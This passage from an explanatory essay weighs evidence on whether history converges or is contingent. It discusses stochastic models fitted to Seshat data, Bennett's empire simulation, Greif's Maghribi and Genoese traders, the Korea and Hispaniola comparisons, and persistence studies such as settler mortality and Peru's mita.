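They also found that polities fall into two clusters, one simple and one complex, but concluded that this was probably a statistical artefact rather than a sign that societies are drawn towards one of two stable types. Each region's record starts at a different date and level of complexity, and covers a limited period. If many records start with villages, the data will contain a large cluster of villages even if nothing keeps societies at that stage. The two groups that Miranda and Freeman found in a version of the same data may have a similar explanation.

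### A common pace

Wand and Hoyer (2022), in *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution*, asked whether societies also become complex at a similar speed. They shifted the timelines of 23 Seshat regions so that each crossed the same level of complexity in year zero, then fitted one S-shaped curve to all of them. The steep part of the curve lasts about 2,500 years, or about 4,000 under a looser definition of where it starts and ends. A curve fitted to a random half of the data predicted the other half with a score of 0.81 out of a possible 1 on the 2018 study's measure of accuracy.

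This is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks. Wand and Hoyer had to drop the 12 regions that never reached the chosen level, including all those in Oceania and Australia. Aligning the remaining regions also removed the differences in when they became complex. The curve therefore shows how fast complexity grew in places where it grew, but we can't use it to estimate how likely that growth was.

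No region completed its rise in complexity under one continuous set of political institutions. Such sets lasted about 500 years on average, and the longest lasted about 1,700. Complexity sometimes fell sharply, then recovered under different rulers and rules, so its growth did not depend on the survival of any particular government.

### Separating drift from random variation

Bae, Shimao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change*, estimate trend and chance together. Their model is

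dx = F(x)dt + √(2D(x)) dW

Here x is the present state of a society, and dx is its change over a very short time dt. F(x), the *drift*, is the average rate of change for societies in that state. D(x), the *diffusion*, measures how much their changes vary around that average, and dW is a random push. Both F and D can differ between states.

Suppose we measure complexity by a single number, with a drift of 1 point per century and a diffusion of 2 at every level of complexity. After t centuries, the trend has added t points. The standard deviation of the random part, roughly its typical size, is √(2 × 2 × t), or 2√t.

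| Time | Change due to trend | Typical change due to chance | Probability of ending below the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 1 | 2 | 31% |
| 4 centuries | 4 | 4 | 16% |
| 10 centuries | 10 | 6.3 | 6% |
| 25 centuries | 25 | 10 | 0.6% |

Although the rules stay the same, chance dominates over one century and trend dominates over ten. A historian studying a single reign could therefore disagree with one studying a millennium about whether history has a direction, even if both describe the same process correctly.

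But a strong trend doesn't make societies converge. In this example, two societies that start out identical both rise, but they are typically about 3 points apart after one century and 9 after ten, and the gap keeps growing. Convergence requires a drift that depends on x, so that societies that are behind catch up. Suppose the drift is 0.5 × (50 − x), which pulls every society towards 50. A 10-point gap then shrinks to less than a tenth of a point on average after ten centuries, and the random spread levels off at about 2 points.

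### What the Seshat regions show

Bae and colleagues fitted the model to 358 observations from 25 Seshat regions between 3800 BCE and 1800 CE. They described each region by two numbers, the scale of its polities and a measure they call computation, which combines government, infrastructure, information systems and money. They trained neural networks to estimate the drift from the average change that followed each state, and the diffusion from the average squared change.

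The drift was broadly from small, simple polities towards larger ones that processed more information. Random variation was higher across much of the range of smaller polities and lower among large polities that processed a lot of information. Accidents therefore seem to have mattered more while polities were small. But scores already near their maximum have little room to vary, which may partly explain the lower variation among large polities.

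They then simulated 1,000 histories of Latium, the region around Rome, starting from its observed state in 700 BCE. On average, the simulated histories moved towards greater scale and computation, as the real Latium did, but individual histories differed considerably. This suggests that Latium's general direction was likely in the model, though not its exact path. Latium's own history was among the 25 used to fit the model, so the simulation was not an independent forecast.

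Bae and colleagues also measured whether history has a statistical direction, by comparing the probability of each path with the probability of its reverse. In the one-dimensional example, a rise of 10 points is about 148 times as likely as a fall of 10 points over the same period, while a rise of 1 point is 1.6 times as likely as a fall of 1. For most Seshat regions, the actual path was more likely than its reverse, but for several the reverse was about as likely or more likely.

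Only 12 regions had enough closely spaced observations to separate ordinary changes from unusual ones. In 11 of the 12, the ordinary changes favoured the observed direction, while the unusual changes sometimes reinforced and sometimes opposed it. In Latium the two kinds of change nearly cancelled out. This suggests that the trend came mostly from ordinary changes.

### Unusual changes and what followed them

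Bae and colleagues identify unusual changes by scoring each one on how improbable it was under the model. A change scores 2 if the model would produce one that extreme only once in 100 times, and 3 if only once in 1,000. With about 333 changes in the Seshat data, chance alone should produce about three scores of 2 or more. Latium alone had at least three, so history seems to contain more large jumps than the model's bell-shaped randomness would produce.

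Two further scores describe what happened next. The *bridge score* is high if the middle of three successive observations is surprising given the ones before and after it. The *endpoint score* is high if the third observation is surprising given the first. In the simplest case, drift and diffusion are about the same before and after the jump, and a jump that scores 3 in a two-number description like the Seshat one gives the following results.

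| What happens after the jump | Label | Bridge score | Endpoint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The society returns to its expected path | Recovered | 6 | 0 |
| It keeps the shift, then changes normally | Localized | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| It shifts by the same amount again | Persistent | 0 | 6 |
| It moves somewhere else that was also unlikely | Off-path | High | High |

The labels are easy to misread. A "localized" change is a single accident whose effect remains, as we would expect on the contingency view. "Persistent" means the unusual movement continues.

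Latium departed from its expected path twice in a row. Its scale jumped around 100 BCE, and its computation (information processing) jumped about a century later, as the Roman Republic gave way to the empire. Scale again grew first. Latium also left its expected path around 600 CE, when the Lombards were expanding and Italy was fragmenting, and then returned to it.

These scores cover only the next observation, usually a century later. They can't distinguish an effect that lasted 200 years from one that lasted 2,000. They also miss a society that drifts far from its expected path in small steps that each look normal.

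### Modern countries

Bae and colleagues applied the same model to 148 countries from 1992 to 2022, using measures of democracy, economic inequality and income per head. Among poor and middle-income countries, the drift led towards moderate democracy and fairly high inequality. Among richer countries, it led towards either high or low democracy, depending on where a country started. Between the two, the drift was weak and random variation was high.

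A rich country with a middling level of democracy could therefore become more or less democratic, and a small event might decide which. In Seshat, by contrast, variation was highest among small polities. The amount of chance in a society's path seems to depend on its situation and on which institution we measure, so no single percentage could hold for all of history. The two datasets also cover very different lengths of time, and chance can hide a trend over thirty years that would be obvious over a thousand.

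Some of the unusual changes coincide with well-known events. South Korea had a fairly localized one in 1998, during the Asian financial crisis and the country's first transfer of presidential power to the opposition. The United States had an off-path change in 2017, when its democracy score fell.

### What the model counts as chance

Each region has only one history, so Bae and colleagues estimate what else could have happened to Latium from what happened to Egypt, Mexico and other places when they had similar scores. They acknowledge that this requires assuming the societies are comparable. Galton's problem also arises again, because the model treats the random pushes in different regions as independent, although one empire could change several regions' scores at once.

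The model also assumes that a society's likely futures depend only on its present state. It gives two regions with the same scores the same range of likely futures, even if one has just grown rapidly and the other is in decline. If serfdom left a mark on a society that its scores don't capture, the model would treat the effect as chance. Bae and colleagues tested this assumption and found little correlation between successive changes after accounting for drift and diffusion. This suggests that past changes have no strong short-term effect beyond what the scores capture, but short, patchy records could easily hide a weak effect that lasts for many centuries.

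"Chance" in this model means everything the chosen measurements leave out. It includes rulers' decisions and bad harvests, but also coding errors and stable local advantages that a better dataset would record. Diffusion therefore gives only an upper limit on how much was accidental, and even that limit holds only if the model is right about the trend.

Bae and colleagues also stress that an unusual change need not have had an outside cause or been a critical juncture. A plague might cause a large jump that no decision could have prevented. It is also possible for a critical juncture not to affect the scores, if the old order narrowly survived.

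### A history without individual leaders

Bennett's simulation takes the opposite approach. It starts from rules about how states behave and checks whether those rules reproduce the historical map. It divides Africa and Eurasia into regions of about 25,000 square kilometres. Every two years, each farming state's population grows, and the state may attack its neighbours. It takes a region if it can send at least 20 percent more warriors there than the defender. When warriors become too numerous for the land that supports them, the state splits and its two halves fight a civil war. Once steppe nomads acquire cavalry, the states they threaten become better at war and can grow larger.

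In Bennett's model, all farming states follow the same rules and differ only in military efficiency and circumstances. Random choices about where to attack and how a state splits represent what Bennett calls the "flair and folly" of leaders. Across 32 runs, the model explained 73 percent of the variation in where large states existed over 3,000 years, compared with 60 and 65 percent for two earlier models. Scheidel remarks that, according to current orthodoxy in the humanities, such a result should not be possible.

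Bennett's result is good evidence that the broad geography of empires doesn't depend on a particular sequence of talented rulers. But the 73 percent measures where large states existed and for how long, regardless of who ruled them. If Carthage had defeated Rome and ruled the same land for the same length of time, the map Bennett tried to match would look the same and the score would be no lower, even though Roman law, Latin and perhaps Christianity could all have been missing.

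Bennett also built historical information into the model. He placed the first states in the Nile valley and the Fertile Crescent in 1500 BCE and in the Yellow River valley in 1200 BCE, and set the dates at which new technologies arrived. Nomads in the model form confederations once the farming states within their reach have about 6 million people, a threshold he chose to match the date of the first historical confederation.

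Changing these settings shows what the results depend on:

- Without the nomadic threat, very large states never appeared.
- When camels came into military use in 600 BCE instead of 900 BCE, states spread more slowly into Europe and India.
- When cavalry began near China instead of north of the Black and Caspian Seas, a large Asian state appeared about 200 years earlier, but no very large state arose in southwest Asia.

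Chance mattered even when the settings stayed the same. In about one run in eight, early Near Eastern states happened to expand away from the steppe, and the first nomadic confederation sometimes appeared in east Asia several centuries later. We learn more about contingency from these experiments than from the 73 percent figure, because they show what each outcome depended on.

The model fails most clearly in Europe and south Asia after 500 CE, where it predicts a few huge empires, as in China, instead of the many smaller states that existed. Bennett concludes that some other factor must have kept these regions divided, and thinks cultural and institutional differences probably explain part of what the model gets wrong.

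A good fit doesn't show that a model has the right causes either. Nyman, Ormerod and Bentley (2023), in *A Simple Model of the Rise and Fall of Civilizations*, propose that states arise and dissolve through the same processes of innovation, but a model with different causes could also produce a realistic rise and fall. Researchers therefore need to find facts that the models predict differently. Models may be more useful for ruling causes out. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos describe how Kondor and Turchin used a model to test whether exhausted soil could explain the booms and busts of early farming populations, and found that it could not.

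### Forecasting histories the model has not seen

The next step is to fit these models to one part of history and test them on another. Researchers could estimate drift and diffusion from Eurasia alone, then forecast the Americas from their state in 1 CE. If about 90 percent of the real outcomes fell within the model's 90 percent ranges, and those ranges were narrow, the trend would be real and strong. Wide ranges would rule out little, even if every outcome fell inside them.

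Better measurements would help separate chance from unmeasured causes. If adding rainfall, crops and pack animals to the model greatly reduced the diffusion, much of what now looks like chance would turn out to be the effect of geography. Researchers could also test whether a society's past matters beyond its present scores by comparing societies that reached the same scores by different routes, such as one that had grown and one that had shrunk, and seeing whether their later paths differed.

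A stronger test of Bennett's model would let the simulated societies invent cavalry and long-distance transport on their own, instead of giving them these technologies on the historical dates. Researchers could then compare real history with each run separately. If the runs differed from one another about as much as they differed from real history, the model would have captured both the trend and the amount of chance.

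## Do similar societies diverge under different institutions?

Seshat's scores record whether a polity had courts or officials, but not how those institutions worked or why a similar polity managed without them. Researchers using *comparative institutional analysis* study a few cases closely to answer these questions. They choose societies that were alike in most respects, find a rule that differed between them, and trace how it changed people's behaviour. If societies with the same technology, surroundings and problems kept different institutions for a long time, those shared conditions did not determine which institutions they had.

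### Two cases and many possible causes

The philosopher John Stuart Mill called the underlying logic the *method of difference*. If an outcome occurs in only one of two cases, and the cases differ in only one other respect, that difference must be the cause or an essential part of it.

In *A System of Logic*, Mill denied that comparing nations could isolate the effect of a single policy. If two nations were identical except that one had higher tariffs, a difference in their wealth would prove which policy was better, but he called the idea of finding such a pair "manifestly absurd". Laws have causes too, so two nations that agreed in everything except their commercial policy "would agree also in that". When real nations differ in their tariffs, whatever led one of them to adopt higher tariffs may also have affected its wealth.

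Studies that use only a few cases also have to make four assumptions, which Lieberson lists in *Small N's and big conclusions*: the cause always produces its effect, there are no measurement errors, there is only one cause, and causes don't interact. These rarely hold for societies. If two otherwise similar societies differ in five ways, any of 31 combinations of those differences could explain why their histories diverged.

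Sekhon points out in *Quality Meets Quantity* that researchers need many more cases when chance affects outcomes. Suppose a society has a 70 percent chance of prospering with a certain institution and a 30 percent chance without it. If one society has the institution and another doesn't, there is a 49 percent chance that only the first will prosper. If the institution had no effect and each society had an even chance of prospering, that chance would be 25 percent. One matched pair therefore favours a strong effect over no effect by only about 2 to 1, which is barely stronger than the evidence from Britain's lead in industrialising.

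Tracing the mechanism helps because it produces more predictions to check. If an explanation makes four predictions, and each is twice as likely to come true if the explanation is right than if it is wrong, then four successes favour it by 16 to 1. But this works only if the predictions are independent and the researcher didn't build the explanation to fit them.

### Traders who could not watch their agents

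The best-known study of this kind is *Cultural Beliefs and the Organization of Society* (1994), by the economist Avner Greif. He compared the Maghribis, Jewish merchants who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century, with the merchants of twelfth-century Genoa. According to a later version of the study, *On the Origin of Distinct Institutional Trajectories*, the two groups worked in the same areas, had similar ships and traded similar goods. In both groups, a merchant could earn much more by sending goods to an agent overseas, but the agent could steal them.

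A simple game shows how merchants could solve it. In each period, an agent can earn a wage of w or steal goods worth 10. The agent values income in the next period at 0.9 times the same income now. A lifetime of honest work is then worth

w + 0.9w + 0.81w + … = w / (1 − 0.9) = 10w

If every merchant shuns thieves, a thief gets 10 once and nothing afterwards. Honesty pays as long as 10w is at least 10, so a wage of 1 is enough. If another merchant hires the thief at once, stealing costs the agent only one period's wage, and no wage below 10 will keep anyone honest. Between these extremes, the necessary wage depends on how long a thief stays out of work.

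| Periods a thief spends out of work | Lowest wage that keeps an agent honest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 1.5 |
| Forever | 1 |

For the threat to be credible, merchants who lost nothing must also have a reason to shun the thief. In Greif's explanation, they shun him because they would have to pay him more to keep him honest, even if they feel no outrage and don't think he has a worse character. Suppose each job has a 10 percent chance of ending after any period because of war or bankruptcy. An honest agent finds new work at once, so a wage of 1 is still enough. A known thief who lost a job would never find another, so honest work at wage w for the one merchant willing to hire him is worth only w / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3w. He would steal again unless that merchant paid him at least 1.9. Each merchant therefore prefers an agent with a clean record, as long as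 the others do too.

If other merchants ignore an agent's past, a thief and an honest agent have the same prospects, and merchants must pay both the same wage to keep them honest. No merchant then gains by asking about an agent's record, and without that information merchants can't shun thieves. Shunning thieves and ignoring their past are both stable arrangements. Even if every Genoese merchant had known that collective shunning would lower wages, none could have brought it about alone.

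The same problem can therefore lead to different institutions. As with increasing returns, what is best for one merchant depends on what the others do, so early expectations can decide the outcome. But the game doesn't show that the two outcomes were equally likely, and Greif doesn't think chance decided which group ended up with which. The Maghribis' culture stressed each person's responsibility for the community, and their families had migrated together from Iraq to Tunisia, so they had a network for passing on news. Genoa's culture put more weight on the individual, and by the end of the twelfth century hundreds of its citizens were trading abroad, many of them from newly arrived families.

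Mill's objection applies here, because differences in culture and migration may have affected trade in other ways. The Genoese outcome was in some sense contingent on earlier history, but Greif does not identify a particular event that could easily have gone differently. He also notes that Venice developed differently from Genoa despite a similar cultural heritage, so culture alone did not determine the outcome.

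### The dispute over the evidence

Greif's explanation predicts who should make the safest agents, as well as what agents are paid. If everyone shuns thieves, a merchant who steals while working as someone's agent also puts his own business at risk, because others can then cheat him without being punished. Merchants should therefore be the safest agents. Among 119 Maghribi traders who appear more than once in the letters Greif studied, almost 70 percent acted as both merchant and agent, compared with 21 percent of 190 trading families in Genoa. Counting by family should have raised the Genoese figure, since one brother might invest while another travelled, so the true gap may be larger.

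The two groups also organised boycotts differently. Around 1050, after Sicily's ruler raised taxes on Maghribi traders, one of them wrote to another asking him to stop their friends from sending goods there. The others complied without any formal order, and a year later the ruler abolished the tax. Genoa, by contrast, prosecuted merchants who broke its embargoes. The Genoese had to rely more on law because an agent who feared only one merchant's anger could steal that merchant's goods and go into business for himself.

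Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, reject this account. They argue that the Maghribis used the courts to enforce agreements with agents, and that none of Greif's examples shows a coalition of merchants punishing cheats together. They accept that some Maghribi traders formed a web of trusted associates, which helped with enforcement. In their view, European merchants used much the same mixture of reputation and law.

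Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replied to Edwards and Ogilvie case by case. One case concerned Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling another Maghribi's money. Edwards and Ogilvie had cited an English translation of a letter that mentions a "court". Greif answered that the original word, *majlis*, means any place where people gather, and that the letter is mostly about Abūn's ruined reputation. Abūn complained that "no one has been repudiated as much as I have been". The letter is good evidence that news of an accusation could damage a trader's dealings with people he had not cheated, but one case can't show how often this happened.

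Greif also counted at most four legal disputes about agents among all the Maghribi cases that Edwards and Ogilvie cited, and at most six court records about trade disputes in one collection of 745 documents. Muslims made up between 1.1 and 1.8 percent of the Maghribis' partners and agents, whereas at least 18 percent of the money the Genoese sent abroad through agents went to or with non-Genoese.

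Greif acknowledges that the small number of lawsuits could also mean the courts were so effective that agents rarely dared to steal. He therefore puts more weight on how little the Jewish courts could do. They struggled to track down agents who had moved abroad, and some commercial disputes lasted for generations.

The surviving sources are a bigger problem. Most of the Maghribi evidence comes from the Geniza, a store of discarded papers in a Cairo synagogue, and much of it is private letters. The Genoese evidence comes mainly from notaries' registers of contracts. Letters contain more gossip and less law than contract registers, so the two groups could look different even if they behaved alike. Greif replies that the Genoese left so many contracts because legal enforcement mattered to them, and that the Geniza contains many legal records on other subjects. He also cites a Genoese archive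 of thousands of letters in which merchants didn't publicise one another's misconduct, but those letters date from the sixteenth century, some 400 years too late for a close comparison.

Greif's argument that the Maghribis relied on reputation is stronger than his critics' case against it. The claim that the Genoese relied on it much less is not as secure. Greif had also written his master's thesis on the Geniza documents before he built his model, so its successful predictions are weaker evidence than correct predictions about records he had not read would be.

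The case also can't show whether the two institutions would have converged. Political pressure forced the Maghribis to stop trading in the late twelfth century, and they merged into the larger Jewish communities. Italians eventually drove Muslim traders out of the Mediterranean, but Greif accepts that the records can't show which system was more efficient. Genoa may have won because of its institution or for other reasons, such as naval power.

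### Korea

Korea comes much closer to the pair of nations that Mill thought impossible, because outsiders imposed the difference in institutions. In August 1945 two American officers, working overnight from a map, proposed the 38th parallel as the boundary between the American and Soviet occupation zones. They did not choose it to separate different groups of Koreans. People on both sides shared a language and had lived under one state for centuries, and most of the heavy industry was in the North.

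The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026) reports that South Korea's central bank estimated 2025 income per head at 1.87 million won (about $1,300) in the North and 52.57 million won in the South. The South's income per head was therefore about 28 times the North's. It was $36,963, and Lee (2026), in *Korea's GNI per capita to exceed $40,000 for 1st time in 2026*, reports that the bank expects it to pass $40,000 in 2026.

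The figures for the North are rough. According to the Korea Economic Institute's *What to Make of North Korea’s Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016*, the North has not published regular national accounts since the 1960s. But even if its true income were three times the estimate, the South would still be more than nine times as rich.

The economies of North and South Korea have hardly begun to converge. Jang reported in *North Korea's Per Capita Income Decreased to 1.41 Million Won Last Year* that the South's income per head was about 27 times the North's in 2019. The ratio was 29.7 in 2023 and 28.1 in 2025. If it kept falling at the same percentage rate as in those two years, the gap would take about 120 years to close.

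The divergence of North and South Korea is strong evidence that Korean culture and geography did not determine what institutions Koreans would live under. It is weaker evidence about which institution made the difference, because the two states differed in property rights, foreign trade, military spending, allies and much else, and the North later faced heavy sanctions. Democracy can't explain the start of the South's rapid growth, which began under a military government in the 1960s. By most estimates the North was as rich as the South or richer until around 1970, so a researcher who compared them in 1965 might have drawn the opposite conclusion about whose institutions worked better.

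Korea is also a poor test of whether competition eventually removes weaker institutions. In 1950 the North nearly conquered the South, and within months the South and its allies nearly conquered the North. American and then Chinese armies prevented either side from imposing its institutions on the whole peninsula. Without them, one state would probably have absorbed the other, ending the divergence within five years.

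### Haiti and the Dominican Republic

*Natural Experiments of History* (2010), edited by Jared Diamond and James Robinson, includes Diamond's comparison of Haiti and the Dominican Republic, which share the island of Hispaniola. France controlled the west and Spain the east. By 1789 the French colony held about half a million enslaved people, many times more than the Spanish one. The enslaved population overthrew French rule and founded Haiti in 1804. France later demanded a huge payment for recognising its independence, and Haitians were reluctant to welcome foreign settlers and investors because they feared another European invasion.

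In 1605 and 1606 Spain forced its settlers out of the west to stop them from smuggling, and French settlers later moved in, so the split had little to do with any plan to give the two halves different institutions. But Diamond notes that the east gets more rain and has more good farmland, so part of today's difference in wealth might exist even if one empire had ruled the whole island.

The two societies had differed most in slavery, but that difference soon disappeared. Haiti occupied the Dominican side of the island in 1822 and abolished slavery there, and the Dominicans did not restore it after winning independence in 1844. Incomes diverged much later. Laura Jaramillo and Cemile Sancak found in *Growth in the Dominican Republic and Haiti* (2007) that the two countries had the same real income per head in 1960. By 2005 it had tripled in the Dominican Republic and halved in Haiti, making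 Dominicans six times as rich as Haitians.

If colonial slavery caused this gap, its effect on incomes didn't appear for more than 150 years. That is possible because colonial rule may have left Haiti with a weaker state, which did more damage once rapid growth became possible elsewhere. But governments and policies after 1960 could also explain the gap, and a comparison of only two countries can't separate these explanations.

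### What matched cases can establish

Comparing similar societies can show that the same conditions allowed more than one lasting institution. This counts against the strongest form of the convergence view, that a society's size, technology and environment determine its institutions. The comparison can't show how probable each institution was. Korea is the clearest case of contingency because we can name the decision that divided it, but it has been divided for only 80 years, and selection between societies may take centuries.

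Comparing the same kinds of document from both groups might settle the dispute over the Maghribi and Genoese traders. Private letters from twelfth-century Genoa would be especially useful, as would registers from the Muslim courts that the Maghribis could have used. Historians could hide the names and places, then ask readers to record every threat to sue and every report of a cheat. If Genoese letters contained as many warnings about dishonest agents as Maghribi letters, the contrast between the two institutions would mostly reflect which papers survived.

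On Hispaniola, researchers could compare villages on either side of the border that have the same rainfall, slope and soil, using data on incomes and local rules for each decade since 1800. If a gap opened only after 1960, that would point to recent governments as the cause. An early difference in land ownership or schooling that later widened would point to the colonial past. For Korea, the best evidence would come if the border opened while both states survived. If Northerners then copied most Southern institutions within a generation or two, isolation had kept the two societies different.

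## Do historical shocks leave lasting effects?

The two halves of Hispaniola, or the merchants of Genoa and Tunisia, may have differed in ways that nobody recorded before their institutions diverged. Natural experiments can get around this problem, because an outside shock separated places that had been alike. But for such a case to be evidence of contingency, three things have to be true:

- The shock was close to accidental, so that slightly different events would have spared the places it hit.
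- It changed the institutions of those places, and not only their wealth or population.
- The change lasted, unlike the Black Death's effect on the size of European cities.

Economists have published many studies of historical persistence, which link conditions today to events in the same places centuries ago. One of the best known uses instrumental variables, and another uses geographic discontinuities.

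### Settler mortality

Countries with secure property rights tend to be richer, but this doesn't show that property rights made them rich. Rich countries can afford better courts, and something else, such as trade, could produce both wealth and good courts. Researchers can help separate these explanations with an *instrumental variable*, which affects a country's institutions and affects its income only through them. They divide the variable's effect on income by its effect on institutions to estimate how much institutions affect income.

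*The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001) links differences in colonial institutions to the death rates that Europeans faced. Many Europeans settled in colonies where they could survive, and set up institutions that protected their property and limited the government's power. In colonies where disease killed them, colonial powers built "extractive states", such as the Belgian Congo, to send wealth home. Colonisers knew the risks, and a British committee rejected an island in the Gambia River as too deadly even for convicts, who were sent to Australia instead.

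The study covers 64 former colonies and measures institutions by how well each country protected investors against expropriation from 1985 to 1995, on a scale from 0 to 10. Its main result comes from this division:

effect of institutions = (effect of mortality on income) / (effect of mortality on institutions) = −0.57 / −0.61 = 0.94

Income and mortality are in logarithms here, so a colony with twice the death rate of another has about 0.42 points less protection today and an income about a third lower. Each extra point of protection therefore multiplies income by about 2.6. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that giving Nigeria institutions as good as Chile's could raise its income as much as sevenfold in the long run.

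The division is valid only if old death rates affect modern incomes through institutions alone. One objection is that malaria itself makes countries poor. Acemoglu and colleagues answer that malaria and yellow fever mostly killed newcomers, because local adults had developed immunity. British soldiers in Bengal and Madras died at a rate of 70 to 170 per thousand a year, compared with 11 to 13 for local troops and about 15 for British soldiers at home. This answers the objection well for adults, but malaria also killed many local children. Besides property law, settlers also brought skills, languages and trading connections, any of which could have made a country richer.

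### The dispute over the death rates

Albouy (2012), in a comment also titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, argues that the death rates are unreliable. Only 28 of the 64 countries have a rate from within their own borders. Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Gabon, Angola and Uganda all have the rate from a French campaign in western Mali. The rates for 16 Latin American countries are based on the deaths of 19 bishops, which Acemoglu and colleagues multiplied by 4.25 to match the death rate of French soldiers in Mexico.

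Soldiers on campaign also die of disease much more often than soldiers in barracks, because they have worse food, water and shelter. The original data use campaign rates more often for countries that are now poor and protect property badly. This could make mortality and institutions appear linked even if they are not. Some African rates have a similar problem because they come from labourers whom colonial employers moved and treated harshly.

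Albouy re-estimated how much protection falls with each one-unit increase in log mortality. The standard error in the table is the typical size of the error due to chance, and researchers usually want an estimate to be at least about twice its standard error.

| Data | Countries | Points of protection lost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original death rates | 64 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Only rates from within the country | 28 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
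| Original rates, adjusted for campaigns and labourers | 64 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Both changes | 28 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

With both changes and an adjustment for latitude, the estimate falls to 0.21. The effect of institutions on income is calculated by dividing by this estimate, so if its true value could be close to zero, the calculated effect could be almost anything.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012), in a reply with the same title, object that Albouy discards almost 60 percent of the sample, although nineteenth-century doctors, armies and insurers collected plenty of information on where Europeans died. They also trace much of Albouy's result to the Gambia, which has an extremely high death rate but fairly well-rated institutions. When they cap death rates at 250 per thousand, the relationship becomes robust again even among the 28 countries, though less so if they keep Albouy's adjustment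 for campaigns.

The cap makes sense, since anyone who would refuse to settle at a one-in-four risk of dying within a year would also refuse at a higher risk. But Albouy points out that it removes much of the variation within Africa, so the result depends more on doubtful comparisons, such as Argentina with the United States. Europeans clearly did settle more where fewer of them died, but it is much less certain that this explains a sevenfold difference in income.

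Even if every death rate were correct, the study would be weak evidence of contingency, because mortality depends partly on geography. Mosquitoes would have made West Africa deadly to settlers from any European country. Acemoglu and colleagues also argue that which European power colonised a place mattered much less than whether Europeans could safely settle there. If so, colonial institutions were largely convergent, though the study's claim that institutions affect income could still be correct.

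Where Europeans settled looks more contingent. Europeans did not understand how malaria spread until the end of the nineteenth century, and for much of that century they made little use of quinine, which helps prevent it. If they had learned to control the disease 200 years earlier, they might have settled in very different places.

### Forced labour in Peru

A *geographic discontinuity* study compares places on either side of a line where a rule changes. Climate, soil and culture usually change gradually from place to place, so a sudden jump in living standards at the line probably comes from the rule. In simplified form, researchers estimate

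living standards = J × (1 inside the line, 0 outside) + smooth effect of location + other measured differences + chance

where J is the size of the jump.

*The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell 2010) applied this method to a forced labour system that Spain ran from 1573 to 1812. The *mita* required each of the more than 200 indigenous communities inside its boundary to send a seventh of its adult men to work in the silver mines of Potosí or the mercury mines of Huancavelica. Communities outside the boundary were exempt.

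Much of the boundary follows the edge of the Andes, where altitude changes abruptly. Dell therefore used only a stretch in southern Peru where the two sides are alike. Within 50 kilometres of the line, the average altitude is 4,117 metres inside and 4,096 metres outside. Just before the mita began, Spanish officials set tax rates based on what each community could afford, and these rates were nearly the same on both sides. Dell also left out the city of Cusco, which may be richer today because it was the Inca capital.

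In 2001, households inside the line consumed about 25 percent less than households outside it. Among children aged six to nine, stunted growth was about six percentage points more common inside. The evidence on stunting is stronger because it comes from school records of more than 100,000 children in 185 districts near the line, while the consumption survey covered about 1,000 households in 52 districts. When Dell controlled for location with a smooth function of latitude and longitude, the estimated gap in consumption was only 1.5 times its standard error.

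Dell traces the gap to land ownership. Spain wanted to keep the mita's workers for the mines, so it restricted large private estates inside the boundary and promoted communal landholding there. After independence, Peru abolished communal landholding but gave peasants no enforceable titles, and outsiders seized much of their land. Estate owners outside the boundary had secure titles and enough political influence to get roads built. Large estates were still more common outside the boundary in 1940. The government broke up the estates in the 1970s, but farmers outside the boundary still use the roads to reach markets.

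This is a clear case of path dependence, and better evidence of contingency than settler mortality. Officials chose communities by altitude and distance from the mines, and took only about as many as they needed to supply the workers. If they had decided they needed a few hundred more men, the boundary would have moved outward to include villages that escaped. So although the silver's location was fixed, chance largely determined which side a village near the boundary fell on.

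But the comparison can't show how Peru as a whole would have developed without forced labour, because it measures only the difference between the two sides. People also fled across the boundary to escape the mines. In church records from 1689, 52.5 percent of people in 14 exempt districts had ancestors whom Spain had assigned to live elsewhere, compared with 35 percent in 15 mita districts. If stronger or more skilled people were more likely to leave, part of today's gap could reflect who moved.

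### French reforms in Germany

The mita's long-run effects were a by-product of Spain's demand for silver, whereas French armies set out to change institutions. Between 1792 and 1815 they occupied much of western and north-western Germany, where they abolished guilds and the remains of serfdom and introduced a civil code that made people equal before the law. *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues, 2011) compared 19 German territories by how many years France had controlled them.

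The French victories surprised almost everyone in Europe. France chose territory mainly to defend its borders and spread its revolution, and few people could have foreseen which regions would industrialise. For a German town, occupation was therefore close to accidental. The study uses years of occupation as an instrument for reform and towns' share of the population as a measure of prosperity. Occupied territories urbanised faster in the second half of the nineteenth century, which fits the delayed effect described earlier.

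The German results count against a strong version of the economist Friedrich Hayek's claim that institutions must evolve and that nobody can successfully design them. But the reformers wanted to break the power of nobles, clergy and guilds, and any industrial growth was largely unintended. The case suggests that people can deliberately make lasting changes to institutions without foreseeing the most important consequences.

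The French reforms survived Napoleon's defeat in 1815 only where they still had powerful defenders. In the Rhineland, people who had gained from the new laws fought to keep them, and Prussia, the new ruler, was willing to continue reform. In Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, the old dynasties returned and reversed most of the changes.

Much of the lasting effect may also have been to make legal reform happen earlier. Territories under French control received the civil code between 1802 and 1810. Saxony adopted a code with equality before the law in 1863, and a national code covered all of Germany in 1900. If a territory had such a code from 1805 to 2105 but would otherwise have waited until 1900, the code's contingency would be 95/300, or about 0.3, by the formula of MacAskill and colleagues. The true figure would be higher if the later German codes depended on the French example.

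*The French revolution and German industrialization* disputes when the reforms took effect and whether they formed a coherent package, and it rejects the conclusion that they caused growth. The sample also has only 19 territories, and most of the occupied ones are in the west, so any other western advantage, such as the Ruhr's coal, could produce a similar pattern.

### When neighbours resemble each other

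Nearly all research of this kind has the same problem. Places resemble their neighbours, so a hundred towns in one region may amount to only one or two independent cases. This is Galton's problem again, caused here by proximity rather than shared ancestry.

Researchers usually judge a result by its *t-statistic*, the estimate divided by its standard error. When two variables are unrelated and the observations are independent, the t-statistic is above 2 or below −2 only about 5 percent of the time. Studies of persistence often report t-statistics of 4 or 5, which seem far too large to be due to chance.

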